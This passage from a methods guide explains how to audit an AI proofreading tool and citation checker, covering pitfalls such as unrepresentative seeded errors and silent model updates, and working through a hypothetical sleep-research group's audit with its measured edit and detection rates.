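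Unpublished manuscripts avoid this problem for prose. Reference lists need works of different ages, because many models flag recent papers just for being unfamiliar.

*The seeded errors are unlike real ones.* Suppose a checker catches 95% of invented works and 50% of wrong author lists. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 72.5%. If nine out of ten faulty references in real manuscripts have wrong authors and the tenth is an invented work, it will catch only 54.5%. Reporting the rate for each type lets readers estimate the overall rate for the mix of errors they expect. Real references are also more likely to combine errors. Of the 72 real cases that Kim and colleagues classified, 15 had several kinds of fault, which was rare among the references they altered by rule.

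*The auditor tuned the prompt on the test manuscripts.* A change that raises the score on one manuscript may not help with others. The final measurement needs manuscripts that the auditor didn't use while adjusting the prompt.

*The model has changed since the test.* A silent update probably doubled Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate. An update can also leave the overall rates unchanged if new errors replace old ones. When Kim and colleagues compared their May and September 2026 runs item by item, Opus gave the same verdict on 90% of a shared set of references, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only 75%. An auditor who reruns a test should therefore compare individual verdicts as well as totals.

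### A worked audit

A hypothetical research group studies sleep in shift workers and writes several papers a year. It wants to decide whether to accept a tool's proofreading changes without reading each one, and whether to use the tool's citation checker. It tests both features on its latest paper, an unpublished manuscript with 8,000 words and 60 references.

The group first decides that it will accept edits unread only if no run harms a protected item and the upper limit for introduced errors per edit is below 5%. It will use the citation checker if the checker finds at least three quarters of the faulty references and looking up its flags takes no more than about an hour. The group limits the prompt to corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation, and records the dated model version.

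Two colleagues proofread the draft and find 30 and 24 errors, with 20 in common. The group corrects all 34 to make the clean copy, which still has about two errors by the earlier estimate. A third colleague plants 40 errors in a second copy. She also checks all 60 references by hand, then alters 20 of them.

The tool makes 90 edits in three runs on the clean copy. The group mixes in 30 edits by a human proofreader, and two raters judge all 120. Both raters call four edits harmful, and they disagree about whether two more are, which gives a kappa of 0.79 for harmful versus all other ratings. After discussion, they count five edits as harmful, all made by the tool.

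| Result | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to clean text | 3.8 per 1,000 words (90 in 24,000) | – |
| Introduced errors per 1,000 words | 0.21 (5 in 24,000) | – |
| Introduced errors per edit | 5.6% (5 of 90) | 2.4–12.4% |
| Seeded errors fixed | 90% (average of 36 of 40) | 77–96% |
| Faulty references found, undecided counted as passed | 80% (16 of 20) | 58–92% |
| Faulty references found, undecided counted as flagged | 90% (18 of 20) | 70–97% |
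| Correct references flagged, undecided counted as passed | 7.5% (3 of 40) | 3–20% |
| Correct references flagged, undecided counted as flagged | 17.5% (7 of 40) | 9–32% |

The reference figures come from the first run, as the group had decided beforehand. The intervals for the edits are too narrow because all the edits come from one paper.

The five harmful edits involved three problems. In two runs, the tool changed "may reduce" to "reduces". In two, it changed "sleep latency", the time a person takes to fall asleep, to "sleep delay". In one, it corrected the grammar of a nurse's quoted words. The comparison program caught the deleted hedges and the altered quotation but missed the change to "sleep latency", which wasn't on its list. Of the other 85 edits, 79 were neutral. The six helpful edits were the same two corrections in every run, and they fixed errors that both colleagues had missed.

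None of the human proofreader's 30 edits was harmful, but by the rule of three, her true rate of harmful edits could still be about 10%. The audit therefore can't show that she is safer than the tool.

On the original draft, with its estimated 36 errors, the tool would probably have fixed about 32 and introduced about two. Accepting every change unread would therefore have left about six errors. The changes would still be worth reading, because the new errors could include a claim stronger than the evidence, while most of the errors the tool missed would be slips of language. The tool would have made about 60 changes, so reading them at 20 seconds each would take the author 20 minutes.

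The tool fails the first rule on both counts, so the group decides to use it for proofreading but review every change. The group also adds its technical terms to the prompt and to the program's list of protected items, and plans to test these additions on its next paper.

The citation checker passes, but the audit used only 20 faulty references, so the true detection rate could be below three quarters. The group will look up the flagged and undecided references. If three of the next paper's 60 references are faulty, the group will have about 13 to look up, ten of them correct, which will take just over an hour at five minutes each. The group will leave the checker's repair function off because the audit didn't cover it. The group will run the seeded copy and the 60 references again every month, and repeat the full audit if the verdicts start to change.
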